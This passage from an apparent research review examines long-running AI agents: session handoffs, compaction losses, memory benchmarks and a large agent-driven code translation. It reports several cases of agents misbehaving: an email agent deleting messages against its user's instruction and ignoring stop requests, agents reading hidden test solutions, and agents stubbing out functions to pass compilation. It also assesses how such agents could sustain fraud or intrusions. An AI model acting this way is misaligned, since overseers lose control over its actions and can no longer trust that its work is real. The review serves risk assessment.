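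Credentials need separate treatment, since anyone who stole a log containing passwords could use them. In Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps login tokens for outside services in a secure vault. When the model calls a tool, a separate program fetches the token and makes the connection. A new session therefore has the same access, without the model or the harness ever seeing the token.

An agent can still fail between doing something and recording it. Suppose the canteen's agent orders a dishwasher and the supplier accepts the order, but the process crashes before saving the result. The record shows no order, so a runtime that repeats unfinished steps orders a second dishwasher. To prevent this, the agent can use the same unique purchase number for every attempt, so that the supplier's system recognises duplicates, or check for an existing order before trying again.

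*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a conceptual paper, adds that recovery must restore the context and the view of memory that the model will use to choose its next action. A complete log doesn't guarantee this, because the harness may show the restarted model a different selection of log entries. The model may then choose a different action than it would have without the crash.

### One full cycle of the purchase

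The last of the three quotes arrives on day 3. The agent chooses the machine at £7,800 and emails the finance officer for approval. It can do nothing more until the officer answers, so it updates its notes and the session ends. The harness stores two conditions for restarting the agent: a reply from the officer, or the morning of day 6. Restarting on day 6 leaves the agent a day to chase the officer before the supplier's price lapses on day 7.

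No agent runs for two days, so the purchase uses no tokens. On day 5 the approval email arrives. The harness matches it to the purchase and opens a new session with the standing instructions, the notes and the email. Before acting, the agent checks the notes against sources that can confirm them.

| Notes from day 3 | Check on day 5 |
|---|---|
| The machine costs £7,800, and the supplier will hold the price until day 7 | The supplier's site still shows the offer at £7,800 |
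| The finance officer has yet to approve £7,800 | The email comes from the officer's account and names that amount |
| The total must not exceed £9,000 | The total on the order page, with tax and delivery, is below the limit |
| The agent has not placed an order | The supplier's site shows no order from the school |
| Remind the officer on the morning of day 6 | The officer has replied, so the agent cancels the reminder |

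Looking for an existing order would catch one that an earlier session placed just before crashing, which the notes might not record.

The agent then places the order under the school's purchase number and records the order number and the promised delivery date, day 15. It books the plumber for day 16 and notes that the booking depends on the delivery. Finally, it asks the harness to restart it when the supplier writes or when day 15 arrives, and the session ends.

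### A complete record of an outdated world

If the finance officer had approved the £7,800 on day 8, the saved record would have contained no errors, but the supplier's offer at that price would have expired after day 7. An agent that relied on the record alone would either fail to buy the machine or, worse, order it at a new price that nobody had approved.

An agent's decisions depend on the current state of the project, which a log may not show. Log entries stay true as a record of the past, but they don't cover changes that happened while no agent was looking. *The Stale World Model Problem in Long-Running Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes how an agent builds its picture of the world from files it has opened and replies it has received. Once somebody changes a file or a database elsewhere, that picture is wrong, and the resulting failures are easy to miss and often irreversible.

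Durable execution can even preserve the mistake. An agent that has already placed an order should reuse the saved result so that it doesn't order twice, but reusing a saved price may be wrong. Designers therefore have to separate actions, which should happen once, from observations, which the agent should repeat after a long enough gap.

Approvals can go out of date within minutes. *There Is No Now* (Andreenko, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent writes version 17 of a program, then produces version 18 while a person is still reviewing version 17. The person clicks "Approve", and the release system finds a new version with a fresh approval and publishes it. Every part of the system reports success, although nobody has reviewed the software that is now running. More accurate clocks wouldn't help, because the approval did come after version 18. The record has to include which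 version the person approved.

Checking before acting reduces the risk but can't remove it. The price could change in the minute between the check and the order. It is safer to make the order conditional on the price, so that the supplier's system rejects it if the price is no longer £7,800. Another limit is that an agent can check only the sources it can reach. If the canteen manager cancels the machine by phoning the supplier, the mailbox may contain no record of it.

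### Always-on agents

During 2026, companies turned these mechanisms into consumer and office products. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), published in November, defines such agents as ones that manage context across sessions and act without direct supervision. Despite the name, they are inactive most of the time. When an event starts a run, the agent does its task, records what happened, and stops until the next event. The guide attributes the agents' revival to models with better judgement and to falling prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5.

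The events go to an inbox instead of directly to the agent. Otherwise, a crash could lose an event, and two events that arrive together could start competing runs. In the canteen's case, one run might place the order after receiving the approval while another was still reading the supplier's message about a price rise. The inbox tracks each event's status and can discard duplicates. It is usually a database table, and a separate program takes events from it for the agent to handle. The guide's other components are timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

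OpenAI introduced its always-on agents, called Dots, in September. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each Dot runs on the GPT-6 Astra model and uses a browser on its own cloud computer. Plugins link it to over 4,000 apps. The agent carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. According to *Quantized AI 26/09* (Hahnekamp, 2026), a Dot's background research in connected apps is read-only.

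Some products let the agent decide what to do next as well as when to resume. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026), summarising a report in Wired, describes a "Persistent mode" that OpenAI was testing in August for Codex, its coding agent. The agent would create its own follow-up tasks across sessions and continue until someone put it "to sleep". Such an agent can continue a project without a message from anyone, so its user may have to deliberately end the project.

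The permission limits in a commercial service apply only to the people who use it. Hahnekamp traces the wider interest in always-on agents to OpenClaw, which appeared in early 2026, and notes that CopilotKit released an open-source alternative to Dots shortly after OpenAI announced them. Osmani writes in *Long-running Agents* that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening with a short script and a JSON file, and that most of what the large companies have added makes the pattern recoverable, secure and observable at scale. The system that chatted with volunteers for a week in the romance-scam trial was hardly more elaborate. Somebody planning a fraud could therefore build a system to resume it without relying on a commercial always-on service.

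## What gets lost between sessions, and how do the losses add up?

An agent can resume on time and still fail because its notes or summary are incomplete or wrong. In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often compaction causes such failures. They collected 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three runs. They stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, had a model compress the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue from that summary. The agent could take only as many further steps as the original run had needed.

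The agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average across twelve summarising models, and 68.5% with summaries from Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve. Compaction may not explain the whole drop, because an agent that solves a task three times can still fail, or need a few extra steps, on the fourth attempt. The test is also harsher than ordinary use, since most of the histories would have fitted easily in a current model's context window. But the same agent continued from twelve different summaries of each history, which makes it possible to look closely at what goes wrong.

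### Missing facts and repeated work

In one task, the agent had to find the name of a yacht that a seabird had attacked off New Zealand in February 2014. By its seventh step, it had twice received search results containing the right name, "Seeker 1", among pages of spam. The summarising models first cut what looked like noise. Nine of the twelve summaries omitted the name, and the other three listed it as spam. The agent never searched for it and ran out of steps every time. In the original run, it had needed three more steps to find the name in a birdwatching publication.

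Omissions often lead to repeated work. Among the failed runs, agents repeated completed work 18 percentage points more often when the summary lacked something critical. In the longest web search, the agent spent 145 steps looking for a critic whom an academic had called "a gift to the world". It found the phrase applied to the writer Raymond Tallis, but he didn't fit the other clues. After the model GLM 5.2 summarised the search, the agent returned to Tallis, then tried other candidates until its remaining 49 steps ran out.

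In the canteen dishwasher example, repeated work might mean asking three suppliers for the same quotes again. In a network intrusion, it could also expose the operation, because every repeated search gives somebody another chance to notice.

### Guesses, outdated facts and false endings

A summary can also present a guess as a fact. Another task asked for a girls' school that had merged with a boys' school in the 1990s to form a school with a Latin name. Just before the cut, the agent found Emmanuel College in Australia, which two such schools had formed in 1991. "Emmanuel" is Hebrew, not Latin, and in the original run the agent moved on and eventually found the right school in South Africa. But one summary listed Emmanuel under "Answer Identified", and the agent submitted the wrong girls' school two steps later. Summaries that recorded doubts led to longer searches, most of which still ended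 with a wrong answer.

All twelve summaries also included the school's location in a gold-rush town as part of the question. That clue wasn't in the question, and the agent had introduced it in its own search terms.

Such errors can spread further in shared notes. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, which discusses AI Village, a project in which a group of agents work together, warns that other agents can pick up one agent's hallucination, document it and base decisions on it.

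Outdated facts, unlike guesses, were once correct. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new evidence conflicts with an older memory. When a question assumed the old situation still held, models often accepted the assumption. They also struggled to recognise when a change in one part of a user's life made a memory about another part out of date. The canteen's agent faces the same difficulty when a new delivery date affects the plumber's appointment.

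An outdated record can reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents just after a change to an application's database, then undid the change but left the message confirming it in the history. Models that continued from there completed 28% of the tasks, compared with 45% when the history contained a message that the change had failed. The researchers created the mismatch deliberately, so these figures don't show how often it occurs in practice.

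False records of completion also arise without such interference. Pakhomov and colleagues took their other test cases from 1,350 runs in which agents filled in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan. The agents declared the job done in 1,074 runs, but in 393 of those (37%) the grid still contained a wrong value that the agent had entered and the system had confirmed.

An agent may also stop too early after a reset even when its summary is accurate. One CompAct-Bench task required the agent to find out which of three physical therapists had presented at a conference in 2010. The agent had 140 steps left, but with eleven of the twelve summaries it usually settled on a plausible name without finding a list of presenters. The median wrong answer left more than 80 steps unused. Chen and colleagues attribute these failures to the loss of a habit of checking, which the summaries did not pass on. This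 explanation is hard to confirm, because in the original run the agent looked for the list only long after the point of the cut.

### Prohibitions that disappear

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting emails from her inbox without permission. According to her post, reproduced by Willison (2026), she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. It kept deleting emails despite several messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to intervene.

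The explanation of the cause comes from Yue herself, and she was unsure of part of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she might have missed a leftover instruction to "be proactive". Accounts also differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, whereas the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

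In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They ran 100 sessions in which the agent was told to suggest email deletions but wait for permission before deleting anything. It deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, when the user sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The compaction summary had lost the instruction to wait in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the other 25 (8%). When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

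Across a wider set of tests, compaction preserved only 17% of such side constraints on average. These tests mostly used small or open models, and some of the compaction methods were simple, such as keeping only the latest messages. A separate program can partly fix the problem by extracting the constraints and attaching them to every summary. With this addition, over 90% survived.

Stronger models lose prohibitions too, but to very different degrees. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a program under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write your own implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted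 0.51. The harness included an explicit instruction to keep constraints.

They also examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions. Compaction dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover instructions about what to build from its own files, but it can't recover an instruction to leave something alone if that instruction existed only in the conversation.

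An agent can lose a prohibition without getting worse at its task. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to judge, scores hardly changed whether the harness triggered compaction early or late. A long-running agent could therefore lose a written limit that its developer relies on for safety and remain just as capable. However, the study doesn't show that lost rules cause cheating, because the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction.

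### A formula for the losses

Suppose a project takes n sessions, each of which succeeds with probability p. Between sessions there are n − 1 handoffs, and each keeps what the next session needs with probability q. If one failure anywhere ruins the project, its chance of success is

P = pⁿ × qⁿ⁻¹.

With 15 sessions and p = 0.98, the project succeeds about 74% of the time if handoffs lose nothing. With q = 0.97, the success rate falls to 48%. If the agent checks its notes against the world at the start of each session and catches 80% of the losses, the loss per handoff drops from 3% to 0.6% (q = 0.994) and the success rate rises to 68%.

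| Sessions | No handoff losses | q = 0.97 | q = 0.994, after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| 15 | 74% | 48% | 68% |
| 30 | 55% | 23% | 46% |

These values of p and q are illustrative, and real ones vary widely. If each handoff in the 15-session project worked only as often as the average continuation in CompAct-Bench, the project would succeed less than once in 2,500 attempts. Yet Salle and colleagues found no decline in GPT-5.4's scores even in runs with 16 or more compactions, so q must have been close to 1 on those tasks.

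Much of the difference probably comes from where the agent's progress is stored. In CompAct-Bench's programming tasks, the half-finished code stayed in place. When the cut came three-quarters of the way through, an agent with no history or summary still finished 72% of the tasks by continuing from the code, compared with 16% when it started from scratch with the same number of steps. A summary raised the figure to 86%. In web research, the findings existed only in the history, and success fell from 53% after an early cut to 35% after a late one. Handoffs could therefore be more reliable in an intrusion that leaves working access to a network than in a fraud that depends on remembering what a victim wrote.

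The arithmetic also means that a small gain in accuracy per step can let an agent go much further without an error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how many steps an agent can take before its chance of an error-free run falls to a given level s. If accuracy per step is a constant p, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p). An agent with 99% accuracy reaches a one-half chance after about 69 steps, while one with 99.5% accuracy takes about 138, even though a short test would barely distinguish the two.

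### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula wrongly assumes that losses are independent. If each of the three rules in the program-rebuilding task had an independent 31% chance of disappearing at every compaction, the rate the first summaries suggest, an average of fewer than 0.1 rules would survive ten compactions. The actual average was about one, partly because some models keep rules much better than others.

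When losses cluster in certain projects, more projects succeed than the formula predicts. Suppose half of all 15-session projects lose nothing at their handoffs and the other half have a 6% chance of a serious loss at each one. The average chance is still 3%, but 52% of the projects succeed instead of 48%. Errors and failed checks can also cluster, because the gap that causes an error can prevent the agent from catching it. An agent that has forgotten the plumber, for example, will not think to check the plumber's diary.

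The formula also assumes the agent gets no second attempts. *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of errors by language-model agents, found that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 57% of later errors, and from 76% when the later error was of the same type as the first. If the agent in the 15-session project repaired half of its failed sessions, p would rise to 0.99 and the overall result would rise from 48% to 56%.

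Retrying works less well on problems an agent has already got wrong. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) retested agents on 185 such problems on three occasions, with up to two full attempts each time. Plain retrying solved only 9.7% of the problems on all three occasions. Having the agent repair its mistake and keep a written lesson raised this to 18.9%. A long deadline therefore helps most when the agent can learn from a failure and carry the lesson forward.

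Finally, a single q doesn't reflect how much the facts differ in importance. Forgetting why the canteen rejected the second-cheapest dishwasher probably does no harm, while forgetting the £9,000 limit could cost the school money, even though the dishwasher arrives on time and the formula counts the purchase as a success. In the inbox experiment, most sessions that lost the prohibition ended without a deletion. A fraudster's agent might likewise forget dozens of details about a victim without consequence, then lose the victim by forgetting one name.

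### When forgetting helps

Keeping the full history avoids a lossy handoff, but a longer history can itself make an agent less accurate. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a list of words paired with numbers, and on every turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

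To find out why, the researchers edited the history to contain more or fewer wrong answers. Even with an entirely correct history, models were less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, which is consistent with context rot. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. The largest models were almost perfectly accurate after a long, correct history, but they too did worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. Language models learn to produce likely continuations of a text, and after a series of mistakes, another mistake is a likely continuation. Removing the earlier turns reduced the effect.

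Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents reason this way, so the result doesn't apply directly to them. Adding numbers also isn't much like running a project, although the paper reports self-conditioning in more realistic agent tasks too.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents based on small models repeat a call they have just seen fail, and points out that clearing the context also discards the diagnosis of the failure. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) examines conversations in which a user has pressed a false claim on a model. Telling the model to start afresh while the conversation remained in its context window restored normal accuracy in only 2 of 14 model-dataset combinations. Removing the misleading turns restored almost all of the lost accuracy.

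But removing a mistake from the history doesn't undo its effects. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 cases in which an agent had entered a wrong value and tried two ways of putting the correct value into the history. With a note explaining the mistake, the next model got 66% of the remaining entries right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note. Rewriting the history as if the agent had entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The test used GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both much newer than the models Sinha and colleagues used. If the canteen's agent books the plumber for the wrong day, it may do better in a fresh session without the muddled reasoning that led to the error, but it still needs a record of the booking.

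A reset can also help an agent escape an unproductive search. In the search for the critic, runs that continued from eleven of the twelve summaries mostly succeeded, and the successful runs took a median of 14 further steps, compared with 49 in the original run. GPT-5.6 Sol's summary highlighted two relevant search results that the agent had overlooked, and the agent then confirmed the answer in three steps.

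The best time to reset is less clear. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that waiting until the window is nearly full leaves stale or mistaken text in the agent's context, while compacting at fixed intervals can erase information in the middle of a subtask. Wang and colleagues found that prohibitions survived better when the history was shorter, but compacting earlier also means compacting more often. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, million-token models performed about equally well when compacted at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a smaller window, did worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on a test of reproducing research papers. These results give no reason to reset current models early in file-based projects, though they don't show how well the models would perform with a nearly full million-token window.

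### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

The formula's fixed p resembles an influential reading of METR's time horizons. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would need for the task. Its success rate then halves each time the task lengthens by the agent's 50% time horizon. An agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. One rationale, according to Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, is that a task is a series of steps and failing any of them could end the attempt.

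In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, wrote that this was probably wrong. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data, in which the success rate on a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k),

where h is the 50% time horizon. A value of k = 1 gives the constant rate, and lower values mean that the risk of failure per minute falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. Putting these values into the formula gives the following success rates.

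| Task length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| The 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

The lower rows matter most to an assessor. With a constant failure rate, a model would have about a 6% chance of completing a harmful project four times as long as its horizon, whereas the revised curve suggests 20%. Such extrapolations remain uncertain. The curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's, and the two diverge widely for very short and very long tasks. Their estimates of the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

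A falling failure rate also doesn't prove that agents become more reliable as they work. The same curve would appear if each task had its own constant failure rate, high for some and low for others, because most successes on long tasks would come from the tasks with low rates. The difference matters for projects that span several sessions, because a reset might return agents to the riskier early phase if they really do become more reliable during a task, but not if the tasks merely differ. METR's success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because they measure how often agents complete tasks of different lengths, not when during a task they fail.

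## How well do agents carry legitimate work across sessions?

Agents do poorly on most tests that require them to use information from earlier sessions. Yet in 2026 agents completed software projects that ran for many hours or days, including one that might have taken three engineers a year. Much of the difference comes from where the project state was stored and whether agents could recover any part they had lost.

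### Projects spread over many conversations

*RealMem* (Bian, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulates users who pursue several long projects with the same AI assistant, such as a fitness plan, a trip and a piece of academic writing. Each user has about 205 sessions, totalling roughly 270,000 tokens. The projects alternate, so the assistant has to resume one after sessions about another. The 1,415 test questions arise from this work. For example, a user may ask for the next step in a plan, or ask the assistant to add a stop to a trip without extending it.

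Four memory systems extracted facts from these sessions and stored them. GPT-4o answered each question using the 20 entries that a system had retrieved. GPT-4o also graded how well each reply fitted the current state of the project. Average scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.57, and rose to 0.80 when the researchers supplied the correct entries. Imperfect memory therefore accounts for the gap between 0.57 and 0.80, but the rest of the shortfall from a perfect score remains even with perfect memory. The smaller GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 with the correct entries.

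Replacing the retrieved entries with the conversations they came from raised the scores of all three systems that allowed it, in one case from 0.51 to 0.61, so the stored entries had evidently lost useful details. But with perfect selection, the short entries did better than the full conversations, probably because the conversations contain a lot of irrelevant text.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The assistants also had no tools and could only talk about the projects.

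### Failures to write, retrieve and use a memory

A fact from an earlier session may not affect a later decision because the agent didn't save it in a usable form, doesn't find it, or finds it but doesn't use it. Du, Mazza and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these failures apart with *IFCMemoryBench*, a test based on building design. Their agent could query a detailed digital model of a building, but each of the 143 questions also depended on facts that a user had mentioned in earlier chats. For instance, to calculate the carbon emissions from a building's materials, the agent might need quantities from the model and an emission factor from a conversation. On average, each question came after 28 earlier sessions.

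The main experiment used Grok-4.3. Without memory of the earlier sessions, the agent fully answered none of the questions. With the best of four memory set-ups, which extracts individual facts and searches them by meaning, it fully answered 32.4%. When the harness put all the user's earlier messages into the context window, it fully answered 83.2%, so most of the questions were within the model's ability.

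The best set-up retrieved material on the right topic for 90% of the questions, but that material contained the key facts for only 49%. In the dishwasher purchase, the agent might find a note saying that the supplier had answered the question about the kitchen's drain, but not what the answer was.

Some of these facts were missing because of what the system had saved. The 32.4% figure comes from a version that processed the user's messages and the assistant's final answers. When the same system processed only the user's messages, accuracy rose to 52.4%. A set-up that kept notes in a file fell to 16.5% when it had to process everything, including all tool output, and it often wrote no notes. The test exaggerates this effect because the researchers put all the necessary facts in the user's messages, whereas in a real project some would be in the assistant's own calculations.

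Retrieval also depended on how much the agent searched, so the same notes can produce quite different results with different models. Du and colleagues kept the stored memories unchanged and replaced Grok-4.3 with Gemini-3.5-Flash, which made 8.1 searches per question in the best set-up, compared with Grok-4.3's 1.7. Accuracy stayed below 60% but improved with every memory system they compared, though the result for one was uncertain.

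The agent's failures to use facts were clearest when it didn't have to retrieve them. With all the user's messages in the context window, the agent answered 83.2% of the questions. Adding the assistant's earlier answers cut this to 44.1%, even though every fact was still in the context window.

### Acting on old information

Answers to questions are easier to grade than work on a continuing project, but a question-answering test leaves out the actions that make a mistaken memory harmful. *MOMENTO* (Merin, Anugraha and colleagues, 2026) therefore has agents make reservations, place orders and change database records. Each of its 161 tasks spans several sessions with a simulated customer whose wishes change. The agent can search summaries of earlier sessions.

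The five models tested were two versions each of Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, and GPT-5.4-mini. The best overall, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model, solved 78% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but only 48% in all three. The weakest solved 68% at least once and 33% every time. A company that relied on such an agent would care more about the share of tasks solved every time, since a customer usually makes a booking only once.

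In most failures, the agent didn't call a tool it should have called. The missed calls were mainly to tools that look something up, such as a customer's membership benefits, rather than tools that carry out an action. Merin and colleagues conclude that agents treated the history as if it were still current. For example, an agent that had read about a customer's membership the week before didn't check it again.

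The grading is strict, because an agent can fail for omitting a lookup even if it makes the right booking. The main results don't include single-session versions of the tasks, so they can't show how much of the unreliability came from the earlier sessions. The models were also small compared with the ones companies use for their most demanding work.

*MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes later actions depend more directly on earlier ones. Its 701 tasks have about seven linked parts on average. In one group of tasks, the agent buys six products over six sessions, and each must be compatible with the earlier purchases, as a stand must fit a television. In another, travellers join a trip one at a time and make requests that depend on what others have chosen. One may want dinner with Rebecca on the second day, or a hotel rated at least two levels above hers. Agents with almost perfect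 scores on LoCoMo, a test of recalling past conversations, did poorly on MemoryArena.

*Harness the Memory* (2026) reran part of this test in August with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. On the travel tasks, every memory method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. These scores are too low and too close together to show which method is better, and the model may not have been able to plan the trips even with perfect memory.

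### When nothing is reset

The tests so far measure whether an agent has enough of its past available. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent carries its past into tasks that don't need it. They ran ordinary benchmark tasks both separately, each from a fresh start, and one after another, with the conversation and the agent's files preserved.

One set of tasks uses a simulated smartphone with email, contacts and a calendar, and an agent did up to 20 in a row. The other, SWE-Bench Pro, has problems from real software, and an agent worked through up to 40 from the same repository. For each coding problem, the harness restored the software to the version that problem starts from. The context window held 200,000 tokens, and on the coding tasks the harness compacted GPT-5.4's history a median of seven times per repository.

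The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first for separate tasks and then for tasks in sequence.

| Model | Phone: finding information | Phone: taking actions | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 51.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 53.8 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 50.4 → 44.3 |

Two of the three models were hardly affected on average, though they became less consistent. GPT-5.4 solved 44.5% of the coding problems in all three attempts when it started fresh each time, and 36.9% when it worked through them in sequence. DeepSeek's results were worse throughout, although the three models had performed similarly on separate coding tasks.

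All three models also did less work per task, writing 20% to 60% fewer tokens on average. Some of this was sensible, since an agent that already knows a repository doesn't have to explore it again. But the agents also reused their own shortcuts. In one run, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped after 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more. Across 1,574 runs with similar scripts, 77% succeeded when the script assumed a fixed limit and 87% when it checked that it had fetched everything. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the tasks.

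Keeping more of the history made results worse. With a million-token window, which preserved nearly all of it, coding results fell by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek. Salle and colleagues' compaction experiments had left open how well models work when a million-token window is nearly full. They did badly in this test, where much of the text concerned other problems. With a window of only 32,000 tokens, the models also lost accuracy on the phone tasks, even when they did them separately.

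Agents also carried useful discoveries from one task to the next. In a pilot run with a faulty set-up, agents found that they could read the correct solutions in the repository's hidden history. By the third task they succeeded every time. No agent did this when the tasks ran separately, because each reset erased what it had learned.

Froger and colleagues also trained Meta's Muse Glimmer-30B to work without resets. The model solved 45.8% of the coding problems separately but only 25.6% in sequence. They trained it on sequences of phone tasks, starting from a long existing history.

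| Version of Muse Glimmer-30B | Separate coding tasks | Coding tasks in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the training | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| After training on isolated phone tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| After training on phone tasks in sequence | 48.0% | 42.0% |

An evaluator who gave the model only separate tasks would have measured a gain of about two points instead of sixteen. Most of the improvement came from practice with a long history, since training on single tasks that followed such a history raised the sequence score to 41.3%. The model trained on sequences used less text to get its result, and when working in sequence it tested its code more than twice as often as the original. It also improved on MemoryArena, where its progress on the travel tasks rose from 3.1% to 10.3%. That is still very low, but the improvement suggests that some of the weakness in multi-session tests comes from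 how developers have trained models so far and could shrink quickly.

### Translating Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, and Anthropic's Claude Code is built on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, had agents translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that up to 64 agents at a time converted 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Sumner estimates that it would otherwise have taken three engineers a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so his account is not independent. But Willison (2026) examined an ordinary installation of Claude Code and found signs that it was already running the Rust version.

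The preparation created a written record that every agent could use. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other agents then worked out from the code how long each piece of data must stay in memory and recorded the results in a table. Sumner tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.

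For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two others looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but none of the reasoning behind it. Sumner wanted it that way because an agent tends to be biased toward getting its own code accepted, so a fresh context was an advantage for reviewing.

None of the code worked at first. When the agents tried to compile it (convert it into a form a computer can run), the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. The harness sorted these by file and distributed them among the agents. The agents later used the same process to fix failures in Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. No agent had to remember what work remained, because running the compiler or the tests produced a new list.

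Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents and changing their instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the full translation, agents began disrupting one another's unfinished work with git commands, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, agents that were supposed to make the code compile replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. They also added long comments to justify their workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

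The state of the project was therefore divided. The repository held the progress, the guide and table held the shared decisions, and the compiler and tests could reproduce the list of remaining work. Sumner kept the purpose in mind and noticed when the agents satisfied an instruction without achieving its aim. Each agent needed to know only about its own small part. The project shows that a well-organised system can keep work going for 11 days, but it is weaker evidence that a single agent could have kept track of everything.

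Bun's tests didn't catch every mistake. Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all since repaired. In one case, an agent set a limit to a temporary value of 64 and left a comment that a later phase would supply the right one, but none did. This cut the number of file names Bun could keep track of from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects had more than that. Anyone reading the code could have found the comment, but no test failure alerted anyone to it.

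### Rebuilding programs without help

*MirrorCode* describes a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI developed with METR to test how large a software project an agent can complete alone. The agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its code. It can run the original any number of times, read the documentation and see example inputs. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent never sees.

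Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of around 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI counts as nearly perfect. On one of the largest programs, an agent worked for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600.

An agent can run for 19 days without working successfully throughout. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest score on the benchmark at launch, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes an estimate by the benchmark's developers that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could have rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

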